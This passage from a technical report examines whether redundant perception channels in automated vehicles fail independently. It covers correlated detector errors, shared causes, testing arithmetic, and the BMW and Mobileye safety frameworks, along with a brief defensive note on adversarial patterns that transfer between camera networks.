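In the hard-scene example, ρ is about 0.31, but much smaller correlations also matter, especially when the detectors are accurate. At an error rate of 1%, a correlation of only 0.01 doubles the joint error rate, from 0.01% to 0.02%.

In Nagao and Machida's simulator test of object detectors, the first two detectors had an average error rate of 18.6%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on at most 3.4% of the items, but both were wrong on 9.6%. These items included all kinds of objects and false detections, not only missed pedestrians.

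The largest set of vision models compared in this literature was tested on answering questions about photographs, not on detecting objects. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families on 20,001 questions. The correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, so choosing a model from another family removed only a small part of it.

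Bugaud calculated an effective dimensionality of 2.86, so the 17 models had roughly the diversity of three independent ones. If all M models have the same pairwise correlation ρ, this measure equals:

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ²)

With ρ at 0.53, the effective number of models cannot exceed 1/ρ², or about 3.6, no matter how many models a developer adds. The number depends on the definition. A common formula for effective sample size uses ρ in place of ρ² and gives only about 1.7 for the same 17 models. A safety case should not treat either figure as a failure rate.

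The accuracy-weighted vote of all these models scored 86.70%, only slightly above the best single model's 86.29%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. Bugaud then had each family vote internally before the families voted with one another. This raised the score on those questions from 0% to 26% but slightly lowered it on a much larger group of easier questions, so the overall score barely changed. More elaborate weighting brought small overall gains.

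These correlations may overstate those between pedestrian detectors. The benchmark scores each answer against those of ten people, so a question on which people disagree lowers every model's score. The models also had error rates of about 14% to 40%, far too high for a braking system. Still, the study suggests that a difference in brand or architecture is weak evidence that models fail independently.

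Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of small classifier on the same 2,000 photographs. Two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors, but these correlated only weakly with the errors of decision-tree methods and simpler networks. This fits Littlewood and Miller's idea that different inputs can be hard for different methods. However, decision trees working directly on pixels are not serious candidates for detecting pedestrians, and even a weak correlation can matter when error rates are low.

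Li and colleagues also adapted several pretrained networks to four image data sets. The networks that did well on one data set tended to do well on the others, which shows that the quality of a pretrained network carries over to later tasks. It is plausible that two detectors with the same starting network also miss the same people, but the study compared only average error rates, which don't show whether they do.

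The test by Shi and colleagues is closer to the problem of missed pedestrians, because their models had to find objects in images. On most of their data sets, a second vision-language model found few of the objects that the strongest one had missed. None of these studies measured how often pedestrian detectors miss the same person on real roads, so a developer cannot use a correlation from them in a safety calculation.

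### Tracing the shared causes

If two teams train their networks on the same public data set and it contains no wheelchair users, θ is close to 1 for a person in a wheelchair, and another network trained on the same data adds almost no protection.

Shared labelling rules are harder to notice, because the test data often follow them too. If the rules classify a person on an electric scooter as a vehicle, both detectors learn not to report a pedestrian, and the test counts both as correct. The measured correlation between their failures is then too low, because it omits the error they share most consistently. Knight and Leveson similarly could not detect a fault that all 27 programs shared with the reference program, but such a fault could only have strengthened their conclusion that the programs did not fail independently.

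A pretrained backbone is a network that has learned general image features and that a team adapts to its own task. If these features barely separate a person in dark clothes from a dark wall, adapting the backbone may not restore the difference. Two teams that start from the same backbone can then build detectors with the same weakness, even if they use separate pedestrian data.

Detectors that share a sensor can't jointly fail less often than the sensor does. If dirt or glare blinds the only camera in 0.05% of scenes with a pedestrian, every detector that relies on it misses the pedestrian in those scenes. Their joint failure rate in scenes with a pedestrian is therefore at least 0.05%, however well each network is trained. Weather can also impair separate sensors at the same time, though usually to different degrees.

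To find out which cause dominates, a developer can collect the pedestrians that both versions missed and change one thing at a time:

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add similar people to one version's data and retrain it | That version now finds many of them |
| Labelling rules | Have a separate team label the same images by its own rules | The new labels include people whom the old ones left out |
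| Pretrained backbone | Retrain one version from a different starting network | The two versions miss fewer people in common |
| Shared sensor | Look for the person in another sensor's recording | The person is clear there |
| Weather | Compare joint misses in similar scenes with and without fog, rain or snow | Joint misses rise sharply in one condition |

Several causes may act together. For example, the training data may contain no children in fog, and a child in fog may also be barely visible in the image. More training data will then help only when the image still contains enough information to detect the child.

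An attacker can deliberately make several networks fail together by using adversarial examples, including patterns on real objects. These examples often transfer, meaning that a pattern designed to fool one network also fools others the attacker has never had access to. Transfer tends to be more likely between networks that have learned similar features, so shared data and backbones also help the attacker.

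Redundancy calculations also depend on averages that may not hold under attack. In the example, hard scenes made up only 2% of the total because they rarely occur naturally, but an attacker can create them on purpose and can design one pattern to fool several networks at once. A low rate of joint failures on ordinary recordings is therefore weak evidence that the networks will withstand an attack.

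A printed pattern that fools a camera network does not normally change the shape that a lidar measures, so a geometric lidar channel protects against this kind of attack better than a second camera network does. However, lidar has its own weaknesses, and an attacker could target both sensors.

### Shared causes in a causal Bayesian network

A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as a missed object, to the combinations of events that could produce it. In its simple form, it treats the basic events as independent. A causal Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and one cause can have several effects. Each element has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes.

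Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, compared the two methods on a system with two sensors. Sensor 1 misses more objects when they are small or partly hidden, and sensor 2 when traffic is dense or the objects are far away. The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent, so it contains no connection between the sensors.

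In traffic, however, other vehicles hide objects from view. The causal network therefore has an arrow from traffic density to occlusion, which affects sensor 1, as well as an arrow from traffic density to sensor 2. Dense traffic becomes a shared cause. The probabilities in the example, which Gansch and colleagues chose for illustration, imply these miss rates:

| Traffic | Share of scenes | Sensor 1 misses | Sensor 2 misses |
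|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40% | 1.63% | 2.48% |
| Average | 30% | 1.47% | 0.45% |
| Light | 30% | 1.37% | 0.30% |
| All scenes | 100% | 1.50% | 1.22% |

To find how often both sensors miss an object, an analyst multiplies the two miss rates for each traffic density t and then averages over the densities:

P(both miss) = Σ P(t) · P(sensor 1 misses | t) · P(sensor 2 misses | t)

The same calculation as for hard scenes, with traffic density in place of difficulty, gives a joint miss rate of 0.0193%, while multiplying the two overall miss rates gives 0.0183%. The shared cause adds only about 6% because sensor 1's miss rate hardly changes with traffic density. If both sensors had sensor 2's miss rates, it would add 72%.

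The network can also show how a cause does most of its harm. After a fusion step combines the two sensors' outputs, the system misses objects 9.6 times as often in dense traffic as in light traffic. Misses were 8.1 times as frequent when Gansch and colleagues let dense traffic act only on sensor 2, but only 1.2 times as frequent when they let it act only through occlusion. Engineers who want to make the system safer in dense traffic should therefore start with sensor 2.

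Arrows also help to separate causes from associations. In the example, the average miss rate is 2.49 times the rate in scenes without occlusion, but this overstates the effect of occlusion because those scenes also tend to have lighter traffic and larger objects. Removing occlusion and leaving everything else unchanged would reduce misses by a factor of only 1.97.

A fault tree can represent a shared cause if the analyst puts the same event under both branches. But events in a fault tree either happen or do not, so it is awkward to represent a cause that only makes another event more likely. The causal network can represent such a cause easily, but it still cannot account for causes that its designers left out. Gansch and colleagues have not yet validated the approach with data from a real system.

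### What correlated versions still add

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of redundancy but don't necessarily eliminate it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated what voting would have achieved with the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment. On average, a single version failed on 698 of a million inputs and a two-out-of-three system on 37, or 19 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the two-out-of-three system would have failed on about one in a million. Some sets of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

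The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that such gains can justify the cost. He thought three versions of ordinary quality could be more reliable than one excellent version that took the same total effort, and he expected this advantage to grow as the required reliability rose.

Littlewood and colleagues examined that last point by removing the worst programs from the 1986 data one by one, to imitate a better development process. The benefit of voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then rose as high as 92-fold. In another experiment, with 20 programs under six conditions, the benefit ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold and tended to be smaller where the programs were more reliable. The researchers concluded that developers cannot rely on Hatton's claim as a general rule.

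The hard-scene example shows how better training can raise or lower the benefit of voting, which initially reduces failures by a factor of 1.4. If training removes all failures in easy scenes, a single version's failure rate falls from 1.0% to 0.8%, but the factor drops to 1.1 because only shared difficulties remain. If training instead halves the failure rate in hard scenes, a single version's overall rate falls to 0.6% and the factor rises to 2.8. A developer who wants more benefit from redundancy should therefore focus on hard scenes, even if easy ones offer a quicker gain in average accuracy.

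Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. According to a 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separation would limit the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find errors in the requirements. Perception teams face the same choice. Two teams that never talk are less likely to copy each other's mistakes, but they also can't warn each other if, for example, the labelling rules leave out people in wheelchairs.

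Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of ordinary software, so researchers are again studying whether such versions fail independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30%. Failures also coincided more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

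In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI agents. Five agent systems wrote 69 programs in three programming languages from the 1986 specification, and 48 passed the entry test. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs had failures, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 pairs came from different agent systems.

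Many of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, the programs computed the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Programs in all three languages contained this error.

Voting still helped on average. Across all 17,296 possible sets of three programs, the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. The vote never failed in 68% of the sets, while 56% of the single programs had no failures.

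Much of the drop came from outvoting one very poor program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the mean number of failures per program would have been about 173 instead of 387. Voting also did little to correct the common mistake, and the worst sets of three still failed on 419 inputs. Voting among three camera networks could likewise protect a car against one badly trained network, but not against missing a kind of pedestrian that at least two of them have never learned to recognise.

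## Choosing a combination and showing that it is enough

No single mechanism covers hardware faults, systematic faults and functional insufficiencies, so a pedestrian detector needs a combination of mechanisms. The developer then has to show that they rarely fail together.

### Matching mechanisms to errors

| Source of error | Options | Computing cost | Delay | Lost availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
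| Hardware fault: flipped bit in an image or calculation | Memory codes, checksums, rerun | About 6% to 13% more memory, depending on the code, plus reserved time for a rerun | One run, such as 40 ms | Almost none |
| Hardware fault: corrupted weights | Memory codes, reload from protected memory | Little | About half a second | Detector is off during the reload |
| Hardware fault: defective processor | Second processor running the same or another model | Double | None if both run all the time | None while one still works |
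| Systematic fault: bug, wrong label or gap in the required data | Version with different data, labels and team; programmed safety envelope | Double or triple for learned versions, usually less for an envelope | None in parallel; running times add up if an alternate waits for a failed test | Unnecessary braking, depending on the voting rule |
| Functional insufficiency: the image shows the person but the model misses them | Different method, such as lidar geometry | A second sensor and its processing | None in parallel | Braking for harmless objects |
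| Functional insufficiency: the image does not show the person | Different sensor, lower speed | A second sensor; almost nothing for lower speed | 2.5 seconds to slow gently from 54 to 36 km/h | Slower trips, sometimes a stop |

Retries and reloads appear only in the hardware rows because they repeat any mistake the trained model makes. They need few enough resources to suit almost any design. The last three rows account for most of the resources needed and most of the difficulty of proving that the combination is enough.

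### Emergency braking with an attentive driver

With a driver who can still brake, ghost braking is the stricter hazard, at ASIL D compared with ASIL B for a missed pedestrian under the ratings used earlier. The design therefore requires a camera network and a radar to agree before the car brakes hard. The mechanisms act in this order:

1. Memory codes correct single flipped bits, and a failed checksum triggers a recalculation. If the error persists, the system reloads the weights and suspends automatic braking.
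2. A sensor-health check looks for dirt, glare and missing frames. If the camera is impaired, the system switches the function off and tells the driver.
3. The camera network looks for pedestrians while the radar looks for any object on a collision course.
4. If either sensor reports a threat, the car warns the driver.
5. If both report it and the driver does not react, the car brakes.

Suppose a car brakes only when both of its sensors detect a pedestrian, but warns the driver when either one does. If each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians independently, the car fails to brake in 1.99% of encounters but warns the driver in 99.99%. The warning can use the more sensitive rule because a false warning does little harm.

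Suppose each sensor falsely reports a threat for one second in every 1,000 hours. If the false reports were independent, they would overlap once in 1.8 billion hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would then brake for no reason about once in five years. But some objects fool both sensors, such as an advertising figure cut from sheet metal, which looks like a person and reflects radar. If only one in a thousand false reports has a shared cause, the fleet would brake for no reason about once a day.

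The main remaining risk is a pedestrian whom both the driver and the system miss. Suppose the driver fails to react in 1% of dangerous encounters and the braking fails in 2%. If these failures are independent, both happen in 0.02% of encounters. But the driver is a redundant channel that shares some of the camera's weaknesses, including poor vision in the dark. If a tenth of the driver's lapses happen in darkness, where the braking fails 40% of the time, both fail in about 0.06% of encounters.

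### A driverless vehicle

A driverless car cannot switch the function off and leave the rest to someone else. A missed pedestrian now rates ASIL D as well. This design uses a camera network, a radar and a lidar channel that detects solid objects by geometry, with the lidar on its own processor and power supply:

1. The car always keeps to a speed at which it can stop within the lidar's guaranteed detection range, such as 54 km/h for 30 metres.
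2. Memory codes, checksums and reloads protect each processor, while the other channels cover any gap.
3. All three channels run in parallel.
4. The car brakes hard if the lidar finds a solid object within the stopping distance, or if the camera and radar agree on one. A report from the camera alone makes it slow at 2 m/s² until another sensor settles the matter.
5. If the camera is impaired, the car slows further and treats every solid object near its path as a pedestrian. If the lidar fails, the car uses the camera and radar to reach a minimal risk condition.

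Two-out-of-three voting would be simpler, but it lets two weak sensors outvote a strong one. Suppose that at night the camera misses 40% of pedestrians, the radar 10% and the lidar 0.1%, independently within that scene. A majority vote then misses 4.0%, while the rule above misses 0.05%. However, the rule also lets a false lidar return, from an exhaust cloud for instance, stop the car by itself. Letting any one of the three sensors stop the car would go too far, since it triples unnecessary braking, according to the summary of a talk by Mobileye's chief executive in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*.

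The caution about the camera also creates a risk. If only the camera detects a person 30 metres ahead, the car brakes gently from 54 km/h and hits them at about 42 km/h. Dense spray or heavy snow could also make the lidar and one of the other sensors fail together. And above 28 km/h, the car can't stop in time for a child who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, so it has to pass parked vehicles slowly, however many sensors it carries.

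### Searching for shared causes

Both designs depend on channels that seldom fail together. A dependent-failure analysis lists everything the channels share and asks how each item could disable or mislead more than one of them. Training data, labels, pretrained networks and weather belong on the list, and so do less conspicuous parts of the vehicle:

| Shared element | How it could defeat both channels | Test or defence |
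|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A voltage drop restarts both processors | Cut each supply in turn; use separate supplies |
| Clock | Wrong timestamps put objects in the wrong place | Shift one channel's clock and check the voter |
| Calibration | One wrong mounting angle moves all objects sideways | Enter a wrong angle; compare with fixed landmarks |
| Software update | One faulty release reaches both channels | Update the channels at different times |
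| Tracker or planner | It discards an object that both channels found | Inject correct detections and check that the car brakes |

Fault injection shows whether the defences work. For example, at 54 km/h, a clock error of 100 milliseconds shifts the measured positions of objects by 1.5 metres. If only the camera's clock is wrong, the voter may treat one pedestrian as two objects with one vote each. Engineers can find this problem in an afternoon on a test bench, whereas road tests might never produce it.

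Natural conditions need a different search because there may be no broken part to find. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety process behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They point out that radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Rain is another kind of shared cause because it both shortens detection distances and lengthens braking distances.

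Werling and colleagues recommend looking for such factors with experiments that vary several conditions together. In an example with generated data, they changed four factors one at a time in 100 runs and missed the effect of the other vehicle's orientation. When they tested all 16 combinations six times each, for a total of 96 runs, they found both that effect and its interaction with speed. They also advise keeping a factor that has only a weak effect on each of several sensors, because its effect on the joint failure rate can still be large.

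The next step is to test the system on scenes chosen to be hard for every channel. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the automotive AI document to a stop-sign detector. People outside the development team assemble the verification images and add combinations of conditions that human drivers or earlier automated systems found difficult, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. They alter existing images where real ones are lacking.

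Altered images can test a single camera but not a pair of different sensors, because adding artificial haze to a photograph does not show what a lidar would have measured in that fog. To test whether the sensors fail together, a team has to record all of them at once in real fog, spray and snow, with dummies or other safe targets, or use a simulator that reproduces each sensor's physics.

### The testing arithmetic

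If a detector's true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that two channels jointly miss fewer than one pedestrian in a million takes about 3 million encounters without a joint miss. Showing that each channel misses fewer than one in a thousand takes only about 3,000 encounters per channel without a miss, or about 3,700 each for 95% confidence in both results together. Multiplying the two separate limits to get one in a million is valid only if the channels fail independently. The separate tests need about a thousandth as many encounters, but they give no evidence of independence.

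Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, calculated that, in their most favourable case, directly proving a perception system safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two independent channels would reduce the requirement to 52 million frames.

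A small correlation removes most of this saving. With a correlation of 0.01, two channels that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand both miss about 11 in a million instead of one. For the system in their calculation, the saving shrinks from a factor of almost 29,000 to at most 100, so at least 15 billion frames are still needed. The small image classifiers that Gottschalk and colleagues trained had error correlations of 0.58 on letters and 0.65 on photographs, even with separate training data and different architectures. These were simple networks with high error rates, so the figures do not transfer to a car, but they are far above 0.01.

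A team also cannot save effort by first proving that the correlation is low. Gottschalk and colleagues show that this takes about as much data as testing the joint failure rate directly. For example, to show that a lidar misses fewer than one in a thousand of the people whom a camera misses, a team needs 3,000 people whom the camera missed. If the camera misses one person in a thousand, finding them takes 3 million encounters.

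Testing hard scenes separately partly solves this problem. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 occurs in conditions that are hard for both channels, and the team allots half of the one-in-a-million miss budget to those encounters. The joint miss rate in those conditions must then be below one in 2,000, which takes 6,000 encounters to show. In ordinary conditions, each channel must miss fewer than about one in 1,400, which takes about 4,200 encounters to show. If both channels run on the same recordings, the total is about 10,000 encounters instead of 3 million.

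This calculation still assumes independence, but only within ordinary conditions, where it is more plausible. It also assumes that the team has correctly identified the hard conditions and estimated their frequency. If hard conditions make up one encounter in 100, the same tests support a joint miss rate of only 5.5 in a million.

### How BMW's framework treats dependence

Werling and colleagues begin with an example in which a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the person zero, one and two times. For k misses in n encounters, they estimate the miss rate as

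(k + 1)/(n + 2)

which avoids treating a sensor with no observed misses as perfect. The three estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the person in 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so the assumption saves a factor of 100.

They describe independence as an assumption for a first analysis, justified by the different types of sensor. A correlation of only 0.01 between each pair of sensors would raise the result roughly three to six times.

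In the full framework, engineers build a Bayesian network for each hazardous scenario, in which shared conditions influence several sensors. They estimate its probabilities from fleet data and test-track experiments, then simulate many random cases. In one worked scenario, a vehicle partly blocks the lane. Proving the required failure rate directly would take about 2 million successful trials, far too many for a rare situation. In the simulation, the first design exceeds the risk budget for severe injuries by a factor of about seven. The main cause is the car's speed, so the engineers limit how much faster it may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane. The figures are illustrative, but the example shows how an analysis can favour lowering the speed over adding another sensor.

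Of the approaches discussed here, this is the most complete published treatment of the problem, because it assumes independence only after accounting for known shared factors. Its weakness is shared factors that the model omits. In one of its examples, the chosen factors explain about 48% of the variation in a sensor's detection distance, on a logarithmic scale, and the simulation treats the rest as independent noise. If dark, sloping bodywork makes a vehicle hard for two sensors to detect, and the model has no variable for it, the simulation will underestimate how often both fail together. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that parameters for dependent failures are hard to estimate because failures are rare. Their method for correlated leftover errors helps only when there are enough data to measure the correlation.

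They also keep each channel at the original ASIL instead of lowering it through decomposition, arguing that no perception channel is certain to meet the safety requirement alone.

### The industry case for separate sensing channels

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has made the best-known commercial argument for separate channels. One of its channels uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each builds a complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) reported that the company was running a separate development fleet for each channel, and compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

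Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the validation data needed for each channel at tens of thousands of hours, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses its sensors early. The square root of 100 million is 10,000, so the claimed reduction is about what fully independent channel errors would give. Mobileye's account of its safety method states this assumption, giving the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two channels' miss probabilities.

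An earlier paper from the company needs a weaker assumption. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), require only that joint failures exceed the product by no more than a factor c:

P(both fail) ≤ c · P(A fails) · P(B fails)

This is more realistic, since c can be larger than 1. In the hard-scene example from the discussion of correlated failures, c is 32. For two channels that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, a correlation of 0.01 gives a c of about 11. A small c still reduces the test data needed, but showing that c is small again requires data on joint failures.

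The phone comparison also understates how long perception failures can last. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) similarly argues that two independent sensing systems would both have to fail at exactly the same time. But while a phone crash is brief, fog can impair a camera for half an hour, and any lidar miss during that time is a joint failure.

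Separate channels still have advantages. Each can drive a car alone, so engineers can observe its failures without the other channel masking them, and there is no shared fusion network whose errors could corrupt both. Mobileye's two descriptions of True Redundancy do not give a measured rate at which both channels miss the same object. With two fleets, or one car carrying both systems, the company is well placed to measure that rate.

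Mobileye has since extended the idea to decisions that a majority cannot settle, such as where the lane runs. A primary system proposes an answer, a guardian checks it, and a fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it. Mobileye's investor slides give a theorem that if each part fails with probability at most ε, the combination fails with probability on the order of ε². This theorem also requires independent failures. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), by company leaders Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, adds that matching the human accident rate is necessary but not sufficient, because that rate includes accidents caused by drunk and distracted drivers.

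### Whether simulation can rule out common causes

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 suggests that a developer who relies on redundant networks can argue analytically that the networks are free from common-cause failures. It advises basing the argument on verification and validation, and using simulation to demonstrate that such failures are absent.

Simulation is well suited to finding shared causes of failure. It can combine low sun, wet asphalt and a half-hidden child thousands of times, which would be unsafe on a road, and it provides every person's true position. Three million simulated encounters are also affordable. If the simulated scene is realistic, one joint miss is enough to disprove a claim of independence in that scene.

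Using simulation to show that joint misses do not occur is much harder, because the result holds only for the simulated world. Suppose one real encounter in 10,000 involves something the simulator lacks, such as steam from a manhole, and both channels miss the same tenth of the people in such encounters. The joint miss rate is then at least ten in a million, even if the simulation produces no joint misses, and running more simulations does not reduce it.

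Simulation results can also reflect assumptions built into the sensor models. If a developer gives the camera and the lidar separate random errors in fog, the simulated channels will fail almost independently. A useful model has to derive both errors from the same droplets, and the developer has to compare the result with recordings from both sensors in real fog.

TR 5469 calls for evidence that simulation matches reality and notes that physical tests capture random effects nobody has simulated. Simulation can therefore support an argument about known causes, but not the claim that there are no others. Supporting that claim requires recordings from the road, made before and after release.

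### Monitoring disagreements in the field

Once cars are on the road, every disagreement between channels gives engineers a test result without a separate test. If the lidar detects a person whom the camera misses, the car can save the recording, and engineers can look for a pattern. A rise in disagreements may also indicate a dirty lens, a faulty update or a change in the traffic.

When both channels miss a person, they do not disagree, so counting disagreements does not reveal these misses. Suppose both channels find a million pedestrians, the camera alone finds another 1,000, and the lidar alone finds another 1,000. If the channels fail independently, both have missed about one person (1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000). If their misses have a correlation of 0.01, both have missed about 11, but the three observed counts are almost the same.

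Engineers therefore need other sources, such as a random sample of recordings labelled by hand, every collision and emergency manoeuvre, and cases where both channels detected a person late. If a pedestrian first appears on the list at 12 metres, earlier frames may show that the person was in plain view at 40 metres. Such late detections are much more common than complete joint misses and may have the same causes.

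Monitoring also has to lead to action. Werling and colleagues describe both a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the fleet and criteria for shutting the system down on road sections where incidents cluster.

### Questions for an assessor

- Which detector errors could cause a missed pedestrian or ghost braking, and which mechanism handles each?
- If the detector overlooks a person with high confidence, what makes the car respond?
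- Which sensors, data, labels, starting networks, processors and clocks do the channels share?
- How many pedestrians did all channels miss in the tests, and under what conditions?
- Which results depend on independence, and how do they change with a correlation of 0.01 or 0.1?
- Which real recordings support the simulator in conditions that impair several sensors at once?
- How far does the car travel before each fallback takes effect, and what happens if hundreds of cars enter it together?
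- How would the manufacturer find out about a person whom every channel missed?
- Which tests does the team repeat after retraining one of the models?
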